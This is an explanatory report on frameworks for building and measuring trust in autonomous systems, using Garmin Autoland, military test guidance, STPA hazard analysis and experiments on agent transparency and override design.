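# Frameworks for building and measuring trust in autonomous systems

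## What trust and trustworthiness mean in engineering

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control. Examples include aircraft that can land themselves, driverless taxis and some air-defence weapons. The engineers who deploy such systems have to make each one worthy of trust, collect evidence that it is, and keep its users' trust in line with that evidence. Human-factors researchers, test engineers and regulators have worked on parts of this job, but they have not always meant the same thing by "trust".

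On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin lost pressure and they put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft had Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can take over, pick an airport and land without help from anyone on board. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), it engaged by itself when the cabin pressure fell too far. Neither pilot was incapacitated, but they left the system on and watched it fly and land the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

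Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft, said in a statement printed by AIN that the reasons were cloud, mountains, active icing, an unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way the emergency system works. FlightGlobal reported that the pilots stood ready to take over. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was investigating and told Good Morning America only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that Autoland had activated. The account of the pilots' thinking therefore comes from the company, which had some interest in how it sounded.

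### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The pilots relied on Autoland by letting it fly the aircraft. Their trust was what they thought and felt about it. Autoland was trustworthy if it was fit to land that aircraft in that weather, whatever the pilots believed.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) provides the field's usual definition of trust: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions are necessary because someone who can predict a machine perfectly, or who loses nothing when it fails, has no need to trust it.

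Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 account, the most widely used for trust between people, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Some writers go further and call the risky act itself trust. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with everything else that influences behaviour. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, so an operator can trust a machine and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

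People also rely on systems they don't trust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points out that people accept privacy policies they distrust because they want the service. The King Air may be a milder case. Taking back control would have meant giving up all of Autoland's help at once, in cloud and ice over mountains, so a pilot with only moderate trust in the system might well have left it on. The landing, like usage figures in general, is therefore good evidence of reliance but weak evidence of trust.

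For trustworthiness, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws the line in a similar place: trust is a human feature that varies from person to person, and trustworthiness is a system feature that testers can measure more objectively. Published lists of the properties involved run from performance and safety to the ability of humans to take control. A more compact definition comes from an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. For Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets these conditions:

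1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

The last condition makes trustworthiness depend partly on people. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs nothing from its driver for hours and then requires decisive action at once. People are very bad at that kind of monitoring, so he would call the car untrustworthy even if its software met every specification. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images. They helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice costs rose, detection rates did not improve, and some patients fared worse.

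If Tate is right, anyone who calls a system trustworthy has to say for what, where and with whom. Devitt makes the same point with the example of a soldier who has finished basic training. The army trusts that soldier to do certain activities with particular people in a particular context, and anyone who wants to extend that judgement to another domain has to argue for it. Engineers record these limits for a machine as its operational design domain, which covers the places, weather, traffic, threats and tasks they designed and tested it for.

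### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works, and covers whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

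The King Air pilots had little evidence of Autoland's performance, because no aircraft had used it in service before. It was arguable whether their situation fit its purpose. The system is meant for emergencies such as an incapacitated pilot, and these pilots were conscious, though a loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate pilots. They could at least watch the process as it unfolded.

Performance seems to be the main basis of trust when people can observe it. *Trust in automation. Part II*, by Muir and Moray, reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Their ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Trust based only on performance may be fragile. Lee and See expect trust to be stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has one, which would help explain why trust in automation seems robust in some studies and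 fragile in others. Much of their evidence comes from research on relationships between people, so extending the claim to machines is reasonable but not yet established.

### Calibration, misuse, disuse and abuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, credit the idea to Muir's work of 1987. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust") falls short of them. The practical consequences show up in reliance:

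| | Operator relies on the system | Operator does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **System is good at the task in these conditions** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse: paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them |
| **System is poor at the task in these conditions** | Misuse: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge until the ship ran aground | Appropriate refusal |

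Both examples come from Lee and See, who admit that a yes-or-no choice is a simplification, because real automation has many modes and people rely on it by degrees. The outcome of a single event also doesn't show which cell it belongs in, since a poor system can land safely once.

Trust can be about right on average and still fail the operator. Lee and See speak of poor *resolution* when large changes in a system's capability produce only small changes in trust. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or a particular moment. A driver who trusts a car's steering system equally on a clear motorway and in roadworks has low specificity, and will sooner or later land in the bottom-left cell. (Researchers have numerical measures for calibration as well.)

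"Misuse" and "disuse" are two of the four terms Parasuraman and Riley set out in a 1997 paper. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if a detector catches every real fault but gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a fault, operators will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and learn to ignore the alarm.

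*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator's role is whatever is left over. It has no cell in the table because it happens before any operator makes a choice, but Parasuraman and Riley argue that it encourages both misuse and disuse.

More trust is therefore not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) take this view when interpreting a trust questionnaire in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a warning sign. Their suggestion that trust should generally fall in a moderate-to-high range is harder to accept, because low trust is calibrated when a system works badly. Their respondents had watched short videos about facial recognition, and the surveys did not measure how well those systems work.

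These ideas began in supervisory control, the study of people who oversee automatic processes in plants and cockpits. Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people, and Muir and Moray studied the question in laboratory experiments over the next two decades. Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for the ways people's use of automation can fail in 1997, and Lee and See synthesized the research in 2004. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published studies of autonomy in 2012 and 2016, by which time machines were expected to do much more than hold a valve position or a heading. Both studies treated trust as a condition for fielding military systems.

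### Automation, autonomy and the human role

Lee and See define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autonomy is narrower, and writers disagree about where it starts. Devitt says that automated systems pursue predefined goals in a largely deterministic way, whereas autonomous systems learn and adapt, which makes their actions harder to predict over time. The Department of Defense calls a system autonomous if people have delegated a task to it that it can perform without external control. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve this, but an autonomous system may contain no machine learning. The delegation definition is more useful to engineers because they can use it to determine whether a human will be there to catch an error. Under this definition, Autoland is autonomous whether or not any part of it learned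 from data.

The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human *in the loop*, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts without oversight. These levels describe how a system is operating at a given moment more than the system itself. Autoland operates with the human out of the loop when the pilot is unconscious, but the King Air pilots put themselves on the loop. The guidebook's example is a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and waits for a remote operator to steer it through.

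Testers therefore must examine the handovers between levels, including cases where the system needs a human and nobody responds. As people become less involved in operating the system, responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

### Who has to trust the system

Garmin's Autoland was first certified in May 2020, and anyone in the cabin can start it by pressing a button (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The certifier, the owner, the passenger and the people living under the flight path all have a stake in whether it works, but one test report will not meet all their needs.

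Operators must decide when to rely on the system and when to step in. Tate argues that interface design, training and familiarity affect this decision, as do test results. A commander who sends the system on a mission needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in stated contexts. Certifiers need evidence that the system conforms to laws and standards, and they may accept less risk of injury than its manufacturer would.

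Bystanders never agreed to take part, and most cannot understand technical evidence. Tate gives the example of American Airlines, which publicised that its first flight after the Boeing 737 Max returned to service carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This gave regulators no useful information, but it was a sensible message for passengers. Bystanders' beliefs also affect safety, because the drivers around a self-driving car act on what they expect it to do.

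### Design, verification and operation

Design gives a system its properties. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the need. Both produce evidence about those properties. Operation adds a track record and makes operators familiar with the system.

Tate criticizes the popular phrase "built-in trust" because designers can build in much of what makes a system trustworthy, but earning other people's confidence takes further deliberate work. Testing should identify where the system performs well and where it fails. The Department of Defense adds an easily neglected third category, the conditions in which its performance is still unknown.

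Some faults will get through anyway. In *V&V for Autonomous Systems in a Lifecycle Approach to Securing Trust*, Nielsen (2018) cites government and industry studies in which about 70% of software flaws enter during requirements and early design, and about a fifth are found only in operation. He recommends that developers keep collecting data after deployment.

Some systems accumulate experience faster than others. A driverless taxi fleet gains it every day. Garmin counted 1,700 aircraft with Autoland in December 2025 and more than 2,500 by October 2026, yet Daleo found only one recorded real-world activation. After the Colorado landing, the aviation company Blackhawk Group called this level of autonomy "operational and proven". One success shows that the system can work in an emergency, but it barely narrows the range of possible failure rates, so confidence in Autoland must still rest mainly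 on its design and certification.

### Why trust needs renewing

Test evidence describes one version of a system in one range of conditions. When the software changes, engineers have to find out which of the old results still apply. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires new checks that changes made after initial operational testing have not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states (distinct modes of behaviour) and test each one. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need another round of operational testing. The directive also calls for monitoring, because a new operating environment can undermine old evidence even when the software stays the same.

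A system that learns in service is harder to deal with because its behaviour can change without anyone issuing a new version. The political declaration on military AI launched by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by 58 states calls for continued monitoring of such systems to confirm that their safety features still work.

Retesting a system after an update renews the evidence about it, but does not by itself correct operators' trust in it. A crew that learned to avoid a faulty function may keep avoiding it after an update has fixed it, and a crew with years of good experience may miss a fault that an update has introduced. Devitt suspects that people lose trust more readily than they gain it, and that a single error can end their trust in an algorithm with a good record. She argues from examples, such as the press reaction to the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, which do not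 establish the size of the effect. Operators need to know what an update has changed, and may need retraining, before they next decide whether to leave the system on.

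## Turning trust into testable requirements

Tate's three conditions describe a trustworthy system, but a test team cannot test whether a machine does its job well until someone decides which job, how well, in what conditions, and how certain the test result must be. Those decisions are the system's requirements. The Department of Defense counts requirements among the hardest parts of buying any military system, and autonomy makes them harder because engineers can usually specify a vehicle's power supply or radio but often cannot specify its behaviour.

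### How five frameworks divide up trustworthiness

Most attempts begin by breaking trustworthiness into smaller parts. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE, uses three broad headings: people, machine and environment. It separates competency, which a machine has whether or not anyone can measure it, from confidence, which is a human trait. It offers no metrics, but it proposes matching a system's authority to its demonstrated trustworthiness, as regulators do with twin-engine airliners. Regulators let airlines fly these aircraft farther from the nearest suitable diversion airport as confidence in the engines' reliability grows.

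Tate focuses more on the form requirements should take. He would replace general calls for trust and transparency with a finite list of claims, each tied to a particular stakeholder and a level of confidence. This gives engineers a template, but they still need to supply the properties and numbers.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 papers and standards and sorts the qualities it finds into eight categories, from the most objective to the most subjective. In its assessment process, stakeholders discard the qualities that don't matter for the application, rate how critical the others are, and look for a standard and a metric for each. A highly critical quality needs agreeing evidence from several independent methods, while a minor one may need only one. If the system fails on a quality, it goes back to its developers.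 If it passes, that quality may still need monitoring in service. Finding metrics can be difficult. Engineers have good ones for classification, such as recall (the share of real cases that a system finds), but the field has yet to agree on any for cooperation or fairness.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) on each of five dimensions. The performance score reflects how well people know what the system can do, rather than how good it is. PhaseNet, a neural network that picks out earthquake waves in seismic recordings, received level 3 for performance on Italian data because its recall was known to be about 0.80, give or take 0.05, meaning it misses roughly one wave in five. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, received only level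 2 for answering nuclear-science questions because the general benchmarks on which it ranked well did not cover that task.

The Department of Defense puts effective performance first, then lists other properties. Two of these are specific to autonomy: the system should report problems it cannot handle, and people should be able to take control when something goes wrong. The department's guidebook also arranges the factors of trust on three axes that can vary independently. Operators' experience, training and personality affect trust too, but the department leaves military leaders to manage those.

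| Framework | Includes | Omits | Leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE (2017) | People, machine and environment; competency, confidence and authority | A detailed list of properties | Everything: it has no metrics, and concedes that trustworthiness may be hard to observe |
| Tate (2021) | Doing the job, avoiding harm, correct use by people; the confidence each authority needs | A breakdown into technical properties | How much confidence is enough, which he leaves to the authorities |
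| Chance and colleagues (2023) | Eight categories of quality, filtered by application and risk | How users gain or lose trust | Qualities without agreed metrics, such as fairness and cooperation |
| Steinmetz and colleagues (2025) | Performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, usability | Reputation, maintainability and assurance, among others | Whether known performance is good enough for the task |
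| Department of Defense (2025) | Performance, safety, security, reliability, availability, maintainability, understandability, self-reporting, human control; three axes of trust factors | Fairness and privacy, in its property list | Pass marks for the listed properties |

The frameworks disagree most about how to treat the people who use the system. Tate makes correct use part of trustworthiness, while Chance and colleagues assess the machine and leave out the user's trust. Tate's choice seems better for a system that depends on an operator, because a test of the machine alone would miss a handover that no human can manage. None of the five frameworks sets a numerical pass mark, which is reasonable because the right number depends on the mission.

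### From mission to requirement

The Department of Defense derives requirements from the mission by settling four matters:

1. Which decisions must the machine make?
2. What must it know to make them?
3. How will testers tell a good decision from a bad one?
4. In what conditions must it make them?

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries supplies between two depots on a military base. It must decide when to brake, which way to go and when to ask a remote operator for help. To brake at the right time, it must know its own speed, whether anyone is in its path and how far away they are.

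People who write such requirements often copy the way a human does the job. The department advises them to specify what the system must achieve, and to specify the method only if it matters too. The method can matter a good deal here, since a vehicle that delivers its cargo by blocking an ambulance route has not done what its commander wanted. Human drivers would know not to block the route without being told. Plans written for people leave many such assumptions unstated, so requirements for a machine have to state them.

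Scoring the vehicle's decisions is harder than scoring its missions, because it might fail to see a pedestrian and still reach the depot if the pedestrian steps back. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers therefore need to examine how the system reaches a decision. They divide the process into perception (is someone there?), reasoning (will they cross?) and selection (should the vehicle brake?). They cite two incidents in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine at 60 mph. A crash like that could result from a failure at any of the three stages, or from a faulty sensor, and each needs a different repair. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems do not divide cleanly into these stages. For those systems, testers may have little to score except the final action.

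The answer to the fourth question is the operational design domain. For the supply vehicle, it might be paved roads inside the base, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 30 km/h, among pedestrians and ordinary traffic, with no enemy interference. Each condition limits both what engineers must test and what commanders may do with the vehicle. A narrow domain is easier to test, but a vehicle that has to stop whenever it rains may be useless. A broad domain may include situations that the people writing the requirements could not foresee.

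The domain also needs a rule for what the vehicle should do when conditions move outside it. If rain starts during a journey, the vehicle might have to detect it, pull over and call the operator. This can be difficult because a machine gets information about its surroundings through its sensors, as MITRE points out. Fog that takes the vehicle outside its domain may also prevent it from detecting that it has left. MITRE's approach to authority suggests starting with a small domain and adding conditions such as night driving only when there is evidence to support it.

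### Making "detects people reliably" testable

An early draft of the supply vehicle's requirements might say that it "detects people reliably". Two engineers could test that requirement in different ways and disagree about whether the vehicle meets it. The numbers below are illustrative, but the steps would be the same for a real vehicle.

The *measure* depends on the decision that detection supports. The vehicle needs to detect people early enough to stop. At 30 km/h it covers about 4 metres during a half-second processing delay, and another 9 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. That makes about 13 metres, which a safety margin might raise to 20. The measure is then the share of encounters in which the vehicle detects a person while they are still at least 20 metres away. Detection here only requires the vehicle to treat the person as something it must not hit, even if it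 doesn't recognise them as human, though a weapon's detector would need a stricter definition.

The *threshold* might be 99% of encounters. A vehicle that stopped for every shadow could meet it, so the requirement also needs a limit on false stops, perhaps one per 100 km. The people who bear the risk should have a say in both numbers. A 1% miss rate could be far too high on a road with thousands of pedestrians a day, unless another safeguard, such as a second sensor or a lower speed, compensates for the misses.

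The *conditions* come from the operational design domain, with more detail about the people, who may stand, walk or crouch, wear camouflage, or be half-hidden by a parked lorry.

The *confidence level* sets how well the test must guard against a vehicle passing by luck. At 95% confidence, a vehicle whose true detection rate is below 99% should have less than a one-in-20 chance of passing. If the testers allow no misses, that takes 299 encounters. The encounters must be independent, so driving past the same dummy 299 times would not be enough.

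The finished requirement might read:

> On paved base roads, in daylight and dry weather, at speeds up to 30 km/h, the vehicle shall detect at least 99% of people in or entering its path before they are within 20 metres, if they are visible from that distance. It shall make no more than one false stop per 100 km. Testing shall demonstrate the detection rate with 95% confidence.

This requirement is testable because a vehicle can fail it. However, it does not cover anyone who steps out from behind a lorry 8 metres ahead, so a vehicle could pass every detection test and still hit that person.

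### Finding missing requirements with hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such holes. It treats safety as a control problem. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways nobody intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

Analysts begin with the *losses* that stakeholders want to prevent, such as injury or a failed mission. They then identify *hazards*, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control the release but not the wind that carries the material towards a city. For the supply vehicle, one hazard is failing to keep a safe distance from people. Inverting this gives the first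 constraint, that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from people.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. The remote operator directs the driving software, the software commands the brakes, and the sensors send information back. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which can be wrong. In an example from Thomas (2024), vibration from a spacecraft's legs deploying before landing sets off the touchdown signal. The computer registers that the craft is on the ground and shuts off the thrusters in mid-air, causing a crash.

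The third step goes through each command in the diagram and looks for *unsafe control actions*. These take four forms, shown here for the supply vehicle's braking command:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The software does not brake for a person in its path | Brake whenever a person is in the path |
| The controller gives it when it causes danger | The software brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | Do not brake hard when the path is clear |
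| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts to brake only 5 metres from a person, at 30 km/h | Start braking while there is still room to stop |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The software releases the brakes before the person has crossed | Hold the brakes until the path is clear |

In the last step, analysts write *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The software might release the brakes because the person walked behind a parked lorry and dropped out of its process model. No part has broken, and the command makes sense given what the software has recorded. From this scenario, analysts derive a new requirement that the vehicle must keep track of people who disappear from view until it can confirm that the path is clear. They also look for safe commands that the vehicle fails to carry out, such as a command to brake on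 ice.

The same step deals with the person 8 metres ahead. Even if the software brakes the instant they appear, it may be too late because the vehicle was going too fast for the distance it could see. With the braking figures used above, the vehicle can stop within 8 metres only from about 22 km/h or less. The missing requirement is therefore a speed limit near parked vehicles, which no improvement in the detector would have provided.

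The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas that gives some evidence this works in practice. A team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft that was flown by a neural network and had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and machine, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This suggests that the standard processes had missed a lot, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, or whether another method would have found them too.

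The department also warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not itself estimate how probable or severe a risk is. Engineers can use it to identify the need for a rule about parked lorries, but they have to get the 99% figure from another source.

### Where requirements go wrong

Properties can conflict. Chance and colleagues imagine a self-driving vehicle in a crowded market square. It is safest when it stands still, but then it never arrives. British drivers usually edge forward until people move, but Chance and colleagues doubt that this yields a general rule, because the right balance depends on the application and the culture. One specification could treat safety as a limit and score progress within it, requiring the vehicle to stay at least a metre from everyone and below walking pace while minimising its journey time. Testers can check that,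 although somebody still has to choose the minimum distance and be accountable for it.

Requirements can also be too broad or too narrow. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. If the team writes "the arm shall not contact objects", the arm cannot grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the requirement allows the arm to hit anything they left out. A team may then delete the detailed requirements as untestable and keep only a high-level one, which leaves the designer to guess what the arm must avoid. A better version would name the exception (the tool and the surface it rests on) and define obstacles by size. The department recommends including people who have tested autonomous behaviour when the requirements are written, since they are more likely to spot the contradiction while it is still easy to fix.

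A good overall score can hide a failure. Suppose that 5% of the people in the supply vehicle's tests are crouching, and that the vehicle misses 15% of them but nobody else. Its overall detection rate is still 99.25%, which is above the threshold. Applying the threshold to each important group separately would expose the failure, but it requires many more encounters. Two postures, two lighting conditions and two degrees of concealment make eight combinations, which need 2,392 encounters at 299 each. Teams usually have to run many of these in simulation and save the physical tests for the combinations that look worst.

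Adding up different properties causes the same problem. Averaging the scores that Steinmetz and colleagues gave would put ChatGPT at 2.0 and PhaseNet at 1.6, even though only PhaseNet's performance on its task is properly known. They sensibly keep the five scores separate, and a system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for it. PhaseNet stayed at level 1 for bias and robustness because nobody had measured its robustness, although its bias had been studied. Chance and colleagues propose a chart that shows each quality against its own minimum. In their fictitious example, a robot swarm does its task well but fails on idle time because it has too many robots. They also suggest a star rating for the general public, which is easier to read but would hide this kind of detail, so the chart would serve a buyer better.

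A well-written requirement can lose its value once people work towards it. This is Goodhart's law, which the Department of Defense raises in connection with policy. A rule that applies above a certain amount of computing power, for example, encourages developers to stay just below that amount. Directive 3000.09 avoids this by tying senior review to a weapon's decisions to select and engage targets, and it needed only minor changes between 2012 and 2023.

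Testers still need a numerical pass mark. A contractor whose payment depends on detecting 99% of test dummies has an incentive to tune the vehicle to detect dummies rather than people. The limit on false stops keeps the vehicle from passing by stopping too readily, but it does not prevent this tuning. The test team can reduce the incentive by keeping some of the dummies, routes and times of day secret until the final trials, and by comparing the vehicle's test scores with how often it misses real people once it is in use.

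## Designing systems that people can understand and override

Suppose the supply vehicle from the last section stops between the two depots. It may have detected a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, or it may have braked for a shadow. The remote operator has to decide whether to wait or order it forward, which would be dangerous if a pedestrian is there. Live video may not show why it stopped. Engineers therefore build displays that give operators some of the information behind a machine's decisions, along with controls for changing those decisions.

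### What a display should show

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a prominent guide to what such displays should show. In this literature, an agent is a robot or piece of software that pursues goals with some independence. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues adapted the model from a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, people perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model sorts information about the agent into three levels that match these steps.

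US Army researchers built a similar display for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes what the display shows. The table lists these contents beside illustrative messages for the stopped supply vehicle.

| Level | Robotic mule's display | Supply vehicle's display |
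|---|---|---|
| 1. Current state and plan | Its location, goal and resources, and what it perceives of its surroundings and squad | Stopped on the main road to Depot B. Will move when the path is clear. |
| 2. Reasoning | The main motive behind its plan, such as saving time or resources | A person walked behind the parked lorry and has not reappeared. |
| 3. Projected outcome | Predicted use of resources and time of arrival | Expected wait 1 minute. Expected arrival 14:10. |
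| 3. Uncertainty | Auras around the map icons it is unsure about | Arrival between 14:08 and 14:20. Poor view past the lorry. |

An operator may not need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry could decide from the plan and its projected outcome alone. For the stopped vehicle, the reasoning is probably more useful, because the operator can compare it with the video.

Chen and colleagues see transparency as a way to calibrate trust rather than to raise it, so a display that shows that a machine is unreliable should lower trust.

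The form of the information also matters, because adding more gives operators more to read. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, uncrewed vehicles appear larger the sooner they can reach a target and fainter the less suitable they are for the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle. Probabilities are harder to show, because a rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small even though it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, but say the research on this is far from clear.

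### Experiments on transparency

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had college students play the operator of a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and a backup. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added projections and uncertainty. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

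The agent's first choice was right five times out of eight. Students made the best decisions with the fullest display, which helped them follow the agent when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Their response time and workload did not increase, and their trust ratings rose.

Other experiments have found that showing operators more information can slow their decisions. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, the fullest version again produced the best decisions without adding workload, but people took longer to respond. Helldin and colleagues showed operators how accurate and how uncertain an automated target classifier was. The operators classified more targets correctly, but they decided more slowly and their workload went up. A delay of a few seconds could matter a great deal in air defence, even if it hardly matters with a stopped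 vehicle.

The students in Mercado's experiment were also able to catch the agent's mistakes because they had information that contradicted its plan. Seeing the agent's reasoning could help them notice what it had left out. A display helps less when a faulty sensor has misled the machine, because the display repeats the error. In Thomas's spacecraft example, even a fully transparent display would have wrongly shown that the craft had landed.

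Explanations can also make people less critical. The 2018 article on the SAT model describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and gave either no reason, a short reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), or the reason and the age of the information ("Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour"). The researchers were looking for complacency, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it.

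In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the alternative. The short reason made them less complacent, meaning less ready to go along with bad advice, and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information undid both gains. Complacency returned to about its level with no explanation, and participants reported more trust than they did with the short reason.

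In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Explanations helped little overall and seemed to worsen the decisions of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. The researchers suspect that "1 hour" was ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago might still be there or might have cleared. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested a clearer wording.

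More information did not always help in the mule experiments either. Participants were better at understanding the robot's reasoning and predicting its next state when the display included projections. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload was the same throughout. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies of this kind for the Australian defence department. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but further information sometimes made it worse. The results for trust were inconsistent.

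In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators rather than students, who may not behave like professionals in a simulator. The navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. A dissertation on the same application, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. It is encouraging that several studies have found no increase in workload. The best amount of detail still seems to depend on the task, so a design team has to test its own display with its own operators.

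### Machine self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to override a machine would want to know how likely the machine is to succeed. Machine self-confidence is a system's estimate of its own competence at a particular task in particular conditions.

The supply vehicle's software could produce the estimate by simulating the route 1,000 times before each journey, with different traffic, pedestrians and sensor errors. If the vehicle arrives on time without breaking a safety rule in 930 of the simulations, the estimate is 93%. For a single judgement, such as whether an object is a person, engineers can run several separately trained neural networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. A simpler approach is for the system to report what information it lacks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross an area but has no information about where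 it could shelter from enemy fire, so it notifies the operator.

Testers check the vehicle's confidence estimates against outcomes. If the vehicle showed 90% confidence before each of 200 journeys, about 180 should have succeeded. If only 150 did, the estimates are too high, and engineers can rescale them so that the display shows 75% instead. Testers also need to check that success becomes more common as confidence rises. A vehicle that completes 90% of its journeys and shows 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the operator tell a hard journey from an easy one.

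Both the estimate and the check can fail in unfamiliar conditions. If the simulation contains no ice, the estimate will still be 93% on an icy morning. A classifier with categories only for people, cars and lorries has to divide its score among those three, so it might label a loose horse a lorry with 97% confidence. The separately trained networks might all give the same wrong label, because they learned from the same images. Rescaling would not help, because it is based on 200 journeys in ordinary conditions.

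Engineers can add a detector that compares each input with the training data and marks the confidence as unknown when the difference exceeds a chosen limit. If the limit is too strict, an autonomous vehicle will keep asking for help on ordinary roads, and if it is too loose, the detector will fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as a horse. The display should therefore show separately whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, because a confidence figure means little outside it.

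### Authority and handover

Designers must also decide who may make each decision and whose command takes priority when two conflict. In the simplest arrangement, the machine reports problems and asks questions. With more authority, it can take over in circumstances defined in advance, such as when the operator is overloaded or too slow, and hand control back afterwards. With the most authority, it compares its abilities with the person's and takes the initiative when it calculates that it should. In military systems a person usually has the final say, but *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a machine may sometimes need to challenge a person's mistake.

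The rules might let anyone on the base stop the supply vehicle with an emergency button, but let only one named operator at a time order it to move. That operator might have to confirm on video that the path is clear before sending the vehicle past the lorry.

An override can let a person change one part of the plan and leave the rest in place. This is more flexible than switching everything off, as an override would have done in the King Air. For example, if an agent has planned a route around three constraints, an operator who knows that one no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it. Similarly, the supply vehicle's operator could reject its route without disabling its brakes.

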